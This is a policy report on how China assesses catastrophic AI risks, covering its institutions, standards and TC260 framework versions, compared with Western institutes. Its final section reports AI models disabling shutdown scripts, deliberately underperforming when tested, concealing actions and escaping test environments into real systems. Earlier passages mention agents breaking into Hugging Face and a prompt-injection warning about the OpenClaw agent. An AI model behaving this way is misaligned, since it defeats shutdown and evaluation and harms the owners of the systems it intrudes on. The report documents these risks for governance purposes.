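# Frontier AI safety in China: who assesses catastrophic risks, how, and how the results compare with Western efforts

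## What is frontier AI safety in China, and what do the key terms mean?

Frontier AI safety is the effort to find out whether the most capable AI models could cause mass harm, or help someone cause it, and to prevent such harm. In China, the effort involves Communist Party and state bodies, state-backed research institutes, universities and AI companies. It gathered pace in 2023, when Britain and the United States set up government institutes for the same purpose. The Chinese work developed alongside an older system for controlling what online services show the public, and the two share a vocabulary.

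### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so it can stop being one as more capable models appear. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from over 30 countries, including China, defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts.

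Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties, very large damage, or lasting loss of human control over AI. Assessors usually look at cyber attacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In the first three, a malicious user gets help from the model, for instance to find software flaws or complete laboratory steps that would otherwise require expert training. In loss of control, people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. This can happen without a malicious user, so Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction.

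AI companies report that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. The evidence for biology is more indirect. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices.

A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. A dangerous-capability test measures how much the model could contribute to serious harm if its safeguards failed. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still be able to explain the chemistry if its safeguards fail, but it would get a perfect score on a test that only counts refusals.

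The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A user can retrain such a model until it stops refusing requests, and it will still have the capability. Most leading Chinese developers release their models this way.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), it is the second half of the ordinary terms for national security (国家安全) and cybersecurity (网络安全), and Chinese delegates also use it at international summits on AI safety. Context usually makes the meaning clear, but often not in the phrase "AI *anquan*".

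The best-known example is in a party decision on economic and political reform. The Central Committee adopted it on 18 July 2024 at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, and the text became public on 21 July, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024). One sentence reads 加强网络安全体制建设,建立人工智能安全监管制度. In the English version given in Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, the party undertakes to "strengthen the cybersecurity system" and to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese sentence uses *anquan* (安全) twice, and the translator rendered it first as "security" and then as "safety".

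BNN Bloomberg (2024) instead summarised the same commitment as an "AI security supervision system", while the China Media Project (2024), which studies Chinese media and political language, wrote "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Chinese sentence allows both readings, but an English reader of the "safety" version will probably think of dangers that arise from AI, and a reader of the "security" version may think of hackers, leaks and threats to the state.

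Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called the party's sentence the clearest sign yet that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership. Zhuang Rongwen, who had to act on it as director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of AI services, explained the decision to the state news agency on 12 August 2024. According to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the independent social enterprise Concordia AI, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. The misuses he wanted to prevent were more familiar ones: leaks of personal information, fabricated information and violations of intellectual property, none of which is a catastrophic risk.

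A later high-level readout referred to technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China contrasted this with the vaguer sentence of 2024, but the new wording still does not specify which risks the state intends to monitor.

### Three things under one word

Chinese regulators and standards writers put at least three different things under *anquan*: content control, cybersecurity and catastrophic risk.

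Content control means keeping a model from producing material that the party-state considers politically or socially harmful. The national standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top (China Media Project, 2025). A set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The standard also lists risks that Western regulators would recognise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated an earlier version, highlights algorithmic bias, disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement.

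Cybersecurity here means protecting AI systems, their data and their hardware from tampering, theft and disruption. The full title of the finished standard, in CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, begins "Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements", which again includes both English words for *anquan*. Cybersecurity in this sense is separate from the catastrophic risk of AI-enabled cyber attacks, because a company can protect its own servers well and still sell a model that is very good at breaking into other people's.

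Catastrophic risk entered the official documents later, and mostly through guidance. In the first AI Safety Governance Framework, of September 2024, the standards committee TC260 did not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources, reproduce itself and compete with humans for control. Binding documents were slower to address such risks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions from autumn 2024, reports that an initial draft of the generative AI standard mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. When the committee began to turn the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft of the new version did not mention them.

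The mixture also appears in tests. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-funded research institute, runs an evaluation platform called FlagEval with a category for "safety and values". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that in 2024 this category covered both output that "maliciously slanders the CCP" and output that could be used in a cyber attack. It had no test of whether a model could cause harm autonomously or escape human control. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about catastrophic risk from a good "safety" score alone on such a platform.

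The China Media Project doubts that "safety" in China refers mainly to catastrophic risk. Seventeen Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024, and ten of them had also contributed to the standard with the 31 risks. The project takes this overlap as a sign that "safety" in the pledge means political security first. The overlap proves that the same firms do both kinds of work, but not that they meant the same thing by "safety" both times.

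Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, accept much of the sceptical case. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of binding AI rules in China, and they do not expect that to change. But they argue that weapons of mass destruction and loss of control have since become concerns too. Xi Jinping spoke in 2026 of measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Catastrophic risk can be a concern even if content control comes first. Because "safety" can refer to either, one has to check the contents of a Chinese document or test with "safety" in its title before counting it as work on catastrophic risk.

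### Who sets direction, who regulates, who tests

The Chinese system works in layers, with Party documents setting the direction. The July 2024 decision lists about 300 reform measures to be completed by 2029, and Bit Wise describes it as aspirational and abstract, without specific targets. When such a document mentions a subject, officials must act on it, but they have to work out what to do.

Ministries and regulators then write the rules. The CAC has the most leverage, because a company must pass its review before offering a generative AI product to the public. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model over safety concerns. The industry and science ministries also have roles, largely through the research academies and expert committees under them.

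Standards committees turn policy into instructions engineers can follow. TC260 is formally part of the national standards body and works under the guidance of the CAC. Its 2024 framework was a non-binding roadmap, "or even a wishlist", in the words of the China Media Project. But four months later, TC260 published a draft map of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and by autumn 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Sheehan and Singer expect such guidance to become binding much faster in China than in the United States.

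Companies and research institutes do the testing. Several of the institutes also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The layers overlap. Experts from Alibaba, Huawei and leading laboratories helped write the second version of the framework, so the firms that a future standard would bind contributed to its groundwork.

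### Chinese concern up to 2024

For most of the five years before 2024, outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists or officials shared concerns about extreme AI risks. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (August 2024), Sheehan argued that the evidence had shifted. His account is now dated, but it explains where the later institutions came from.

The shift began among scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, director of a major state laboratory, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He and his co-authors concluded that if a system repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses people, the default result without sufficient countermeasures "will inevitably be catastrophic". Others had made this argument before, but Gao is the only scientist to have led the party's Politburo in a study session on AI.

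Policymakers at the time had other priorities. Senior leaders had long used the phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" about AI, which Sheehan reads as referring to national security and China's sovereign control of the technology. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control, but this was soft law from a single ministry. The first two AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, followed over the next year. They required "safety/security evaluations" meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic or social rights.

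The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led the scientists to voice their concern publicly. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence devoted a full day of its conference to frontier AI safety. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner and perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, spoke on the subject more often and more urgently, sometimes jointly with Western colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The party's decision came a year later, which fits Sheehan's view that the concern spread from the technical elite to the leadership, though he cautioned that what China intended to do about it remained an open question.

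### The developers and their distance from the frontier

This report refers often to seven Chinese companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are technology giants that build AI models alongside their other businesses, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are younger firms built around models. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was spun off from Tsinghua University. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a phone maker and a food-delivery service, whereas the American frontier is largely a contest between three companies. Assessing risk across the whole Chinese industry therefore means examining many companies.

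How close these companies are to the frontier depends on the measure. On a capability index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the current lag at six and a half months. The lag may be growing. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports a possible gap of up to nine months and cites export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

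Other figures make the gap look almost closed, but they are consistent with the lag in months. The Next Web (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in the spring, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, from any country, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on an index where GPT-5.2 Pro scores about 152. Eight points is only about 5% of that score, but it is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and corresponds to about four months of progress.

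The difference does not show on easy tasks. When Bloomberg Businessweek had seven American and Chinese models build a website for a fictitious coffee shop, most reached full functional accuracy, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The job cost $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

For safety, the lag in months is the more useful number because it roughly indicates when a dangerous capability first seen in an American model might appear in a Chinese one, quite possibly with weights that anyone can download. The estimate is rough because the index measures general ability, and the lag in biology or hacking could be shorter or longer. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have much better models in private (*China's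 AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*).

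## Which institutions in China assess frontier models?

Three Chinese organisations publish tests of models from several developers: Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research laboratory; the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry; and Concordia AI. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which answers to the city government, also appears to test Chinese models. CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warns users about flaws in released AI software. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) mainly speaks for China abroad.

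### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which China attended. A year later, governments with such institutes held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. China was not one of the network's ten members, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina suggests that China was not a member at least partly because it had no institute.

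By then several groups in China wanted to fill the gap. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, traces the idea of a Chinese institute to a conference in Beijing in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists supported it. Over the next few months new institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an official announcement.

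CnAISDA was launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) sorts its eight founding members into three academic institutions (Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences), three state-backed laboratories (the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute) and two think tanks with government ties (CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development). Singer and colleagues were surprised that the China Center for Information Industry Development was included, since it had done little on AI, and they suspect that it either provides administrative support or represents the interests of industry. Forming a coalition spared the government from choosing among rival institutions.

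Three people gave CnAISDA its standing. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it to foreign audiences in Paris and in a newspaper article, although its website did not list her. Andrew Yao contributed scientific authority and a record of blunt warnings, such as telling a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, the State Council, chaired the launch. He had also chaired the expert committee that called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control.

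How CnAISDA relates to the state is less clear. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), claimed that the new body had government support. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, later publicly confirmed this support. Nobody has publicly explained which ministry CnAISDA answers to, if any. Its English name puts "safety" before "development" and calls it an "association", but its Chinese name reverses that order and calls it a "network".

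### What CnAISDA has done since

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. They found no dedicated staff, research team or budget. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's.

The following month, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event reports. It also gave Chinese companies another opportunity to repeat their voluntary safety commitments. But according to an AI Frontiers article written after the conference, CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own and was not yet equipped to do significant independent work. The article has the same authors as the Carnegie study, so it updates their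 finding but does not confirm it independently.

The 2026 conference had more technical content. On 18 July CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop on evaluation, standards and critical infrastructure. Tsinghua's governance institute co-hosted the workshop and described it in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented Tsinghua's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. His colleague Xu Wei also spoke on benchmarks. Xue Lan spoke on assessing national AI capability, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab spoke on a "maturity model" for safety capabilities.

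All of this was the members' own work. CnAISDA's stated plans are to advance research on evaluation, promote standards and strengthen exchanges with foreign institutes, but do not include its own testing programme. The open discussion included the "positioning and role" of AI safety institutions, which suggests that CnAISDA's role was still under debate 17 months after Paris. For now, CnAISDA is most useful to foreign institutes as a way to reach the Chinese researchers who run tests.

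### Shanghai AI Lab

Of CnAISDA's members, Shanghai AI Lab has published the work closest to a Western frontier evaluation. Its technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) covers seven areas of risk, including cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and deception by the model. The report applies a risk framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. Liu, Yu and colleagues (February 2026), all from the laboratory, published an updated version that covers only five areas and leaves out biology and chemistry, according to Shanghai AI Lab's summary of version 1.5.

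AI Frontiers considers the 2025 report a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously done little on such risks. It notes that the laboratory used Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute, but still rates Chinese safety work as far less mature than American work.

The 2026 report covers both open-weight and proprietary models. Evaluators need no permission to test a version of an open-weight model that has no safeguards, but for a proprietary model they depend on the access the developer sells or grants, which is usually to the released version with safeguards in place.

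The laboratory cannot order a company to submit a model for testing, but it is close to regulators. In March 2026 its director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of a new working group on AI safety under the standards committee TC260. The group drafts standards that a regulator might later enforce. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, CNCERT, a police ministry research institute and a state centre that evaluates information security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the first meeting Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they appear and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. Wang Yingchun, another researcher at the laboratory, explained the state's AI safety framework in a commentary on the CAC's website, as China Daily reported.

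### CAICT and its certificates

CAICT runs the most regular testing programme, in partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that the ministry guides. The alliance had 1,439 member organisations in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). The two bodies' leadership overlaps. Wei Kai of CAICT presented the alliance's annual report at the plenary meeting, and he also represents CAICT as a vice-chair of Zhou's working group.

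The procedure resembles product certification. CAICT announces a round of tests, companies register the models or products they want assessed, and CAICT issues certificates and publishes results. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, credits the alliance with bringing companies in. He also points out the procedure's main weakness, that CAICT anonymises most results. In July 2025 it released test results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two high risk. CAICT was evidently willing to publish bad news, but customers cannot use anonymous results to avoid a risky model.

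Until recently the tests had little to do with catastrophic risk. In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of its benchmark, with a new category for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI calls this the most comprehensive overhaul so far. But the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories. The first results concerned AI agents on personal devices. Agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by operating other software.

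CAICT has some influence beyond the certificates. It asked signatories of the alliance's December 2024 safety pledge to report on their safety teams and test data by mid-March 2025. Concordia AI saw the follow-up as a sign of serious intent, though CAICT could not compel signatories to comply.

### The Beijing institute and CNCERT

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, opened in September 2024, before any institution had taken the national role. Its director, Zeng Yi, had promoted the network idea at the United Nations. CnAISDA's website presents him as one of its leading figures, but his institute is not a member. The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the institute, according to a profile from Beijing Normal University, one of the institute's research partners. The profile also lists six partner companies, none of which is among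 the seven developers in the previous section.

Singer and colleagues compare the institute's role to that of a municipal AI safety institute, but say only that it "appears" to run safety-relevant evaluations of Chinese models. One of its recent products is a tool for auditing the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026.

In mid-March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions in a web page could trick OpenClaw into leaking data, and that the agent might misread what its user wanted or install malicious plug-ins. CNCERT then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. Readers forwarded a People's Daily report on the warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat, according to Concordia AI. CNCERT was responding to a product that many people already used, and its warning was about cybersecurity, not catastrophic risk.

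### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is the only one of the six outside the state system. Its founder and chief executive, according to Sixth Tone, is Brian Tse, an AI safety expert. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* argues that the platform is needed because developers' assessments of their own models lack common standards and independent verification, while one-off tests by outsiders cannot show change over time. Concordia AI launched the second version of the platform in July 2026.

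Concordia AI has no authority over developers. It convenes meetings, advises on policy and publishes a newsletter that covers most of the other bodies in this section. As a result, foreigners often learn about Shanghai AI Lab's safety work from Concordia, which has collaborated on it.

### How the British and American institutes compare

CnAISDA presents itself as the equivalent of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which were both originally called "AI safety institutes". Unlike CnAISDA, both are part of their governments and test models themselves, for instance for abilities useful in cyber attacks or biology.

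| Body | Main task | Resources | Access to models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Represents China in talks with foreign institutes | No staff or budget of its own as of 2025 | Runs no tests; some members do | None |
| CAICT | Tests and certifies AI products, advises the industry ministry | Part of the ministry's system; works with an alliance of 1,439 members | Companies register for tests | Participation is voluntary |
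| UK AISI | Tests for dangerous capabilities, researches safety methods | £50 million a year and over 100 staff, as of mid-2025 | Developers grant access, in some cases before release | None by statute |
| CAISI | Tests models, develops evaluation methods and standards | Part of NIST, the US standards agency | Agreements with developers; downloads open weights | None by statute |

Access before release is the biggest practical difference. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute assess major new models before and after release. An evaluator with early access can find a problem while the developer still has time to fix it, and can sometimes test a version without the usual safeguards. Published Chinese evaluations mostly cover models already on the market. Testing an open-weight model at that stage can prevent little harm, because nobody can recall the copies users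 have downloaded.

The legal difference is smaller than one might expect. The British and American institutes rely on companies' consent, and the White House's newer arrangement for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk is also voluntary. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that this arrangement leaves out open models. In China, the CAC can keep a product from the public, but its reviews grew out of content control. In an interview that ChinAI quotes, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular adversarial testing and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. China therefore has stronger legal power over models, but British and American evaluators get access to them earlier.

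Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University argue that China lacks adequate mechanisms for assessing open-weight models and tracking where they spread. They have proposed a permanent centre that would assess the models' risks and bring together regulators, companies and safety experts.

The gap also matters for diplomacy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* argues that talks will produce little unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through. CnAISDA can attend the talks, but it would have to ask its members to evaluate models and the ministries to authorise follow-through. CAISI can evaluate models, but it too needs others to act on its findings.

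### How independent are the evaluators?

Concordia AI describes its monitor as an effort to evaluate models independently. Unlike a company reporting on its own model, Concordia AI does not belong to any of the developers it scores. But it wrote a risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab, and AI Frontiers credits both organisations with the 2025 test report based on that framework. Agreement between the monitor and the laboratory about a model is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two groups that had never worked together. The two organisations may share assumptions about which risks count, or have chosen tests that miss the same problems.

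These ties do not show that Concordia AI favours anyone. Shanghai AI Lab develops models as well as evaluating them, so Concordia AI's work with the lab could bias results more directly, but only when Concordia AI scores the lab's own models.

A partnership with a commercial developer calls for more caution. An evaluator that writes safety guidance with a company such as Z.ai gains an interest in that company looking responsible, and perhaps in keeping its goodwill. The company's scores could still be accurate, but before relying on them, readers would need to know about the relationship and the test methods, and ideally see someone else repeat the tests. Public comments are much weaker evidence of a tie. When Z.ai delayed releasing a model's weights in August 2026, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly cited safety as the reason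 for such a delay before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. His comment favoured the company, but it was also a factual claim that others could check.

CAICT is in a more awkward position because it tests models from companies it also has to recruit. In July 2025 it tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which had all signed the safety commitments of the alliance that helps it find participants. If CAICT named the worst performers, fewer companies might register next time. That could explain why the results are anonymous, though CAICT may have other reasons.

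Western evaluators have a similar problem. An institute that depends on OpenAI or Anthropic for early access risks losing it after a harsh report, and no statute gives it a right to that access. Government institutes also have national interests. In July 2026 NIST (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, with a chart that compares the best American and Chinese models over time. Neither the US government nor Chinese state laboratories are neutral about how the two countries' models compare. Open weights help because a sceptic in either country can download the model and repeat the test.

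Chinese and Western evaluators are not fully independent of each other either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for which UK AISI provided the secretariat, lists both Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, as contributors. Shanghai AI Lab's use of Inspect is another link. Shared software makes it easier to compare results from Shanghai and London, but a flaw in the software could distort both.

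## What do Chinese rules and standards require of frontier developers?

Chinese law requires AI companies to pass a review before they offer a chatbot to the public, to label what it generates, to secure their networks and to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. None of these rules requires a developer to find out whether its model could escape human control or help someone make a weapon. Officials address those risks in guidance, which carries no penalties. This may change for AI agents, because China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for them.

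### Which documents are binding

Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal government rules can create penalties, so policy papers and guidance cannot, however senior the body that issues them. A technical standard's serial number shows its status. Companies must follow standards marked GB, while GB/T marks a recommended standard and GB/Z a technical guide.

In practice, a regulator can use a recommended standard as the checklist for a compulsory review, which leaves a company that wants approval little choice but to follow it. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, made a similar point about TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the newest version of the committee's main guidance on AI risk. In a state television interview that the news site 杭州网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen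 said that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies.

| Instrument | Force | What developers must do | Timing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | Binding rule | Assess security and file the algorithm | Since August 2023 | Warning, suspension of the service, fines under other laws |
| Cybersecurity Law | Binding law | Protect their networks and data | Amendments in force since January 2026 | Fines of up to 10 million yuan |
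| Incident-reporting measures | Binding rule | Report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities | Since November 2025, within four hours for most companies | Penalties under existing laws, heavier for concealment |
| Labelling standard (GB 45438) | Mandatory standard | Mark AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata | Since September 2025 | Penalties under related laws and rules |
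| Basic safety requirements for generative AI (GB/T 45654) | Recommended standard | Check training data, answers and refusals | Since November 2025 | None directly, but failure can hold up the CAC's review |
| Policy on AI agents | Policy | Detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour | Since May 2026 | None of its own |
| Agent safety standard | Mandatory standard, in drafting | Not yet settled | Still in drafting in September 2026 | Not yet settled |
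| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Grade risks and match safeguards to them | Since September 2026 | None |

### The review before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other state bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers any popular chatbot, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. Officials can also require providers to explain their training data and how the algorithm works. Providers that break the measures face fines under other laws. Where no other law applies, officials can issue a warning and order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the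 case is serious.

The assessment mostly checks the model's answers. TC260 set the pass marks in its February 2024 technical requirements, which were later developed into the recommended national standard. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from a list it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those drawn from a list it should answer. None of these tests measures what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

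The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a frontier model, test it and use it internally for months before the review applies. Some of the most serious known failures have happened at that stage. In July 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

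### Incident reports go to the authorities

The Cybersecurity Law, China's main statute on network security, did not mention AI until the amendments of January 2026. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, but it places no duties on developers. Other amendments raised the maximum fine for companies that fail to protect their networks to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which applies in the most serious cases, such as when a critical system loses its main functions.

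Under the incident-reporting measures, in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within an hour and most other companies within four hours. Both must submit a fuller account of causes and damage within 30 days of the end of the response. Companies that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly can expect leniency.

In China, companies must report serious incidents to officials but have no matching duty to tell the public. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville asks whether a Chinese laboratory would disclose an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, which the victim made public first and OpenAI described later. Because of the reporting rules, Colville considers disclosure by either the developer or the victim less reliable in China. US federal law does not guarantee public disclosure either, but OpenAI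 and Anthropic disclosed their incidents despite weak legal oversight.

Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities also favour official channels. Z.ai published a list of flaws that its model GLM-5.3 had found, and claimed they were all already public. According to Colville, the list later disappeared from Z.ai's website, and the company now promises to publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

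The reporting duty also depends on how much damage an incident does. The thresholds include losses of more than 5 million yuan and leaks of more than a million people's personal data. A developer that caught a model deceiving its testers would probably not have to report it if no damage was done, even though a regulator worried about loss of control would want that warning early.

TC260 has published emergency-response guidelines that help providers of generative AI services classify and handle incidents. The guidelines are part of a series of practice guides. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a newer guide in the series, describes such documents in its preface as practical advice on standards. Providers can ignore the advice without breaking the law, but they must still meet the reporting deadlines.

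### Loss of control in three versions of the framework

TC260's framework has covered the catastrophic risks missing from these rules since its first version, in September 2024. That version presented loss of control as a remote possibility. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* recounts the scenario, in which a future AI might gain resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek external power. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

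In version 2.0, of 15 September 2025, TC260 described how control might be lost if AI made a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then acquired resources, replicated itself and sought power. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that, according to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. TC260 recommended technical measures including kill switches, and advised developers on ways to return to an earlier version of a model.

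Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on where and how widely people use the AI and how intelligent it is. The Carnegie Endowment notes that regulators are supposed to adapt the scheme to their own sectors.

This grading system works better for applications than for frontier models. A hospital regulator can grade a diagnostic tool because it knows who uses the tool and what happens if it fails. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of its future uses, and a model with few users could still give one of them dangerous help with a pathogen. A model's level of intelligence would count towards its grade, but the other two criteria could lower the grade.

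TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps produce the next, and that whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control "needs attention and vigilance". The framework also includes a commitment to study shared guidelines for AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). This term is less ambiguous than *anquan*, although the same sentence makes innovation the first priority.

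The bigger change is that TC260 now treats "behaviour that departs from expectations" as a present problem. Under this heading it lists models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports, without naming any company. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after an order to shut down. Some detected that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Others exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it and broke into real systems outside.

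TC260 places these behaviours among the technical flaws of models, next to false answers and weak safeguards. It still puts the possibility that AI might escape human control altogether in a separate class, with AI's wider effects on society. The distinction matters in practice because the framework groups its countermeasures by the same classes. Developers can test whether a model disables its shutdown script and try to correct that behaviour, whereas in 2024 the framework described little more than a distant scenario. The committee also acknowledges that deceptive models make safety tests less trustworthy.

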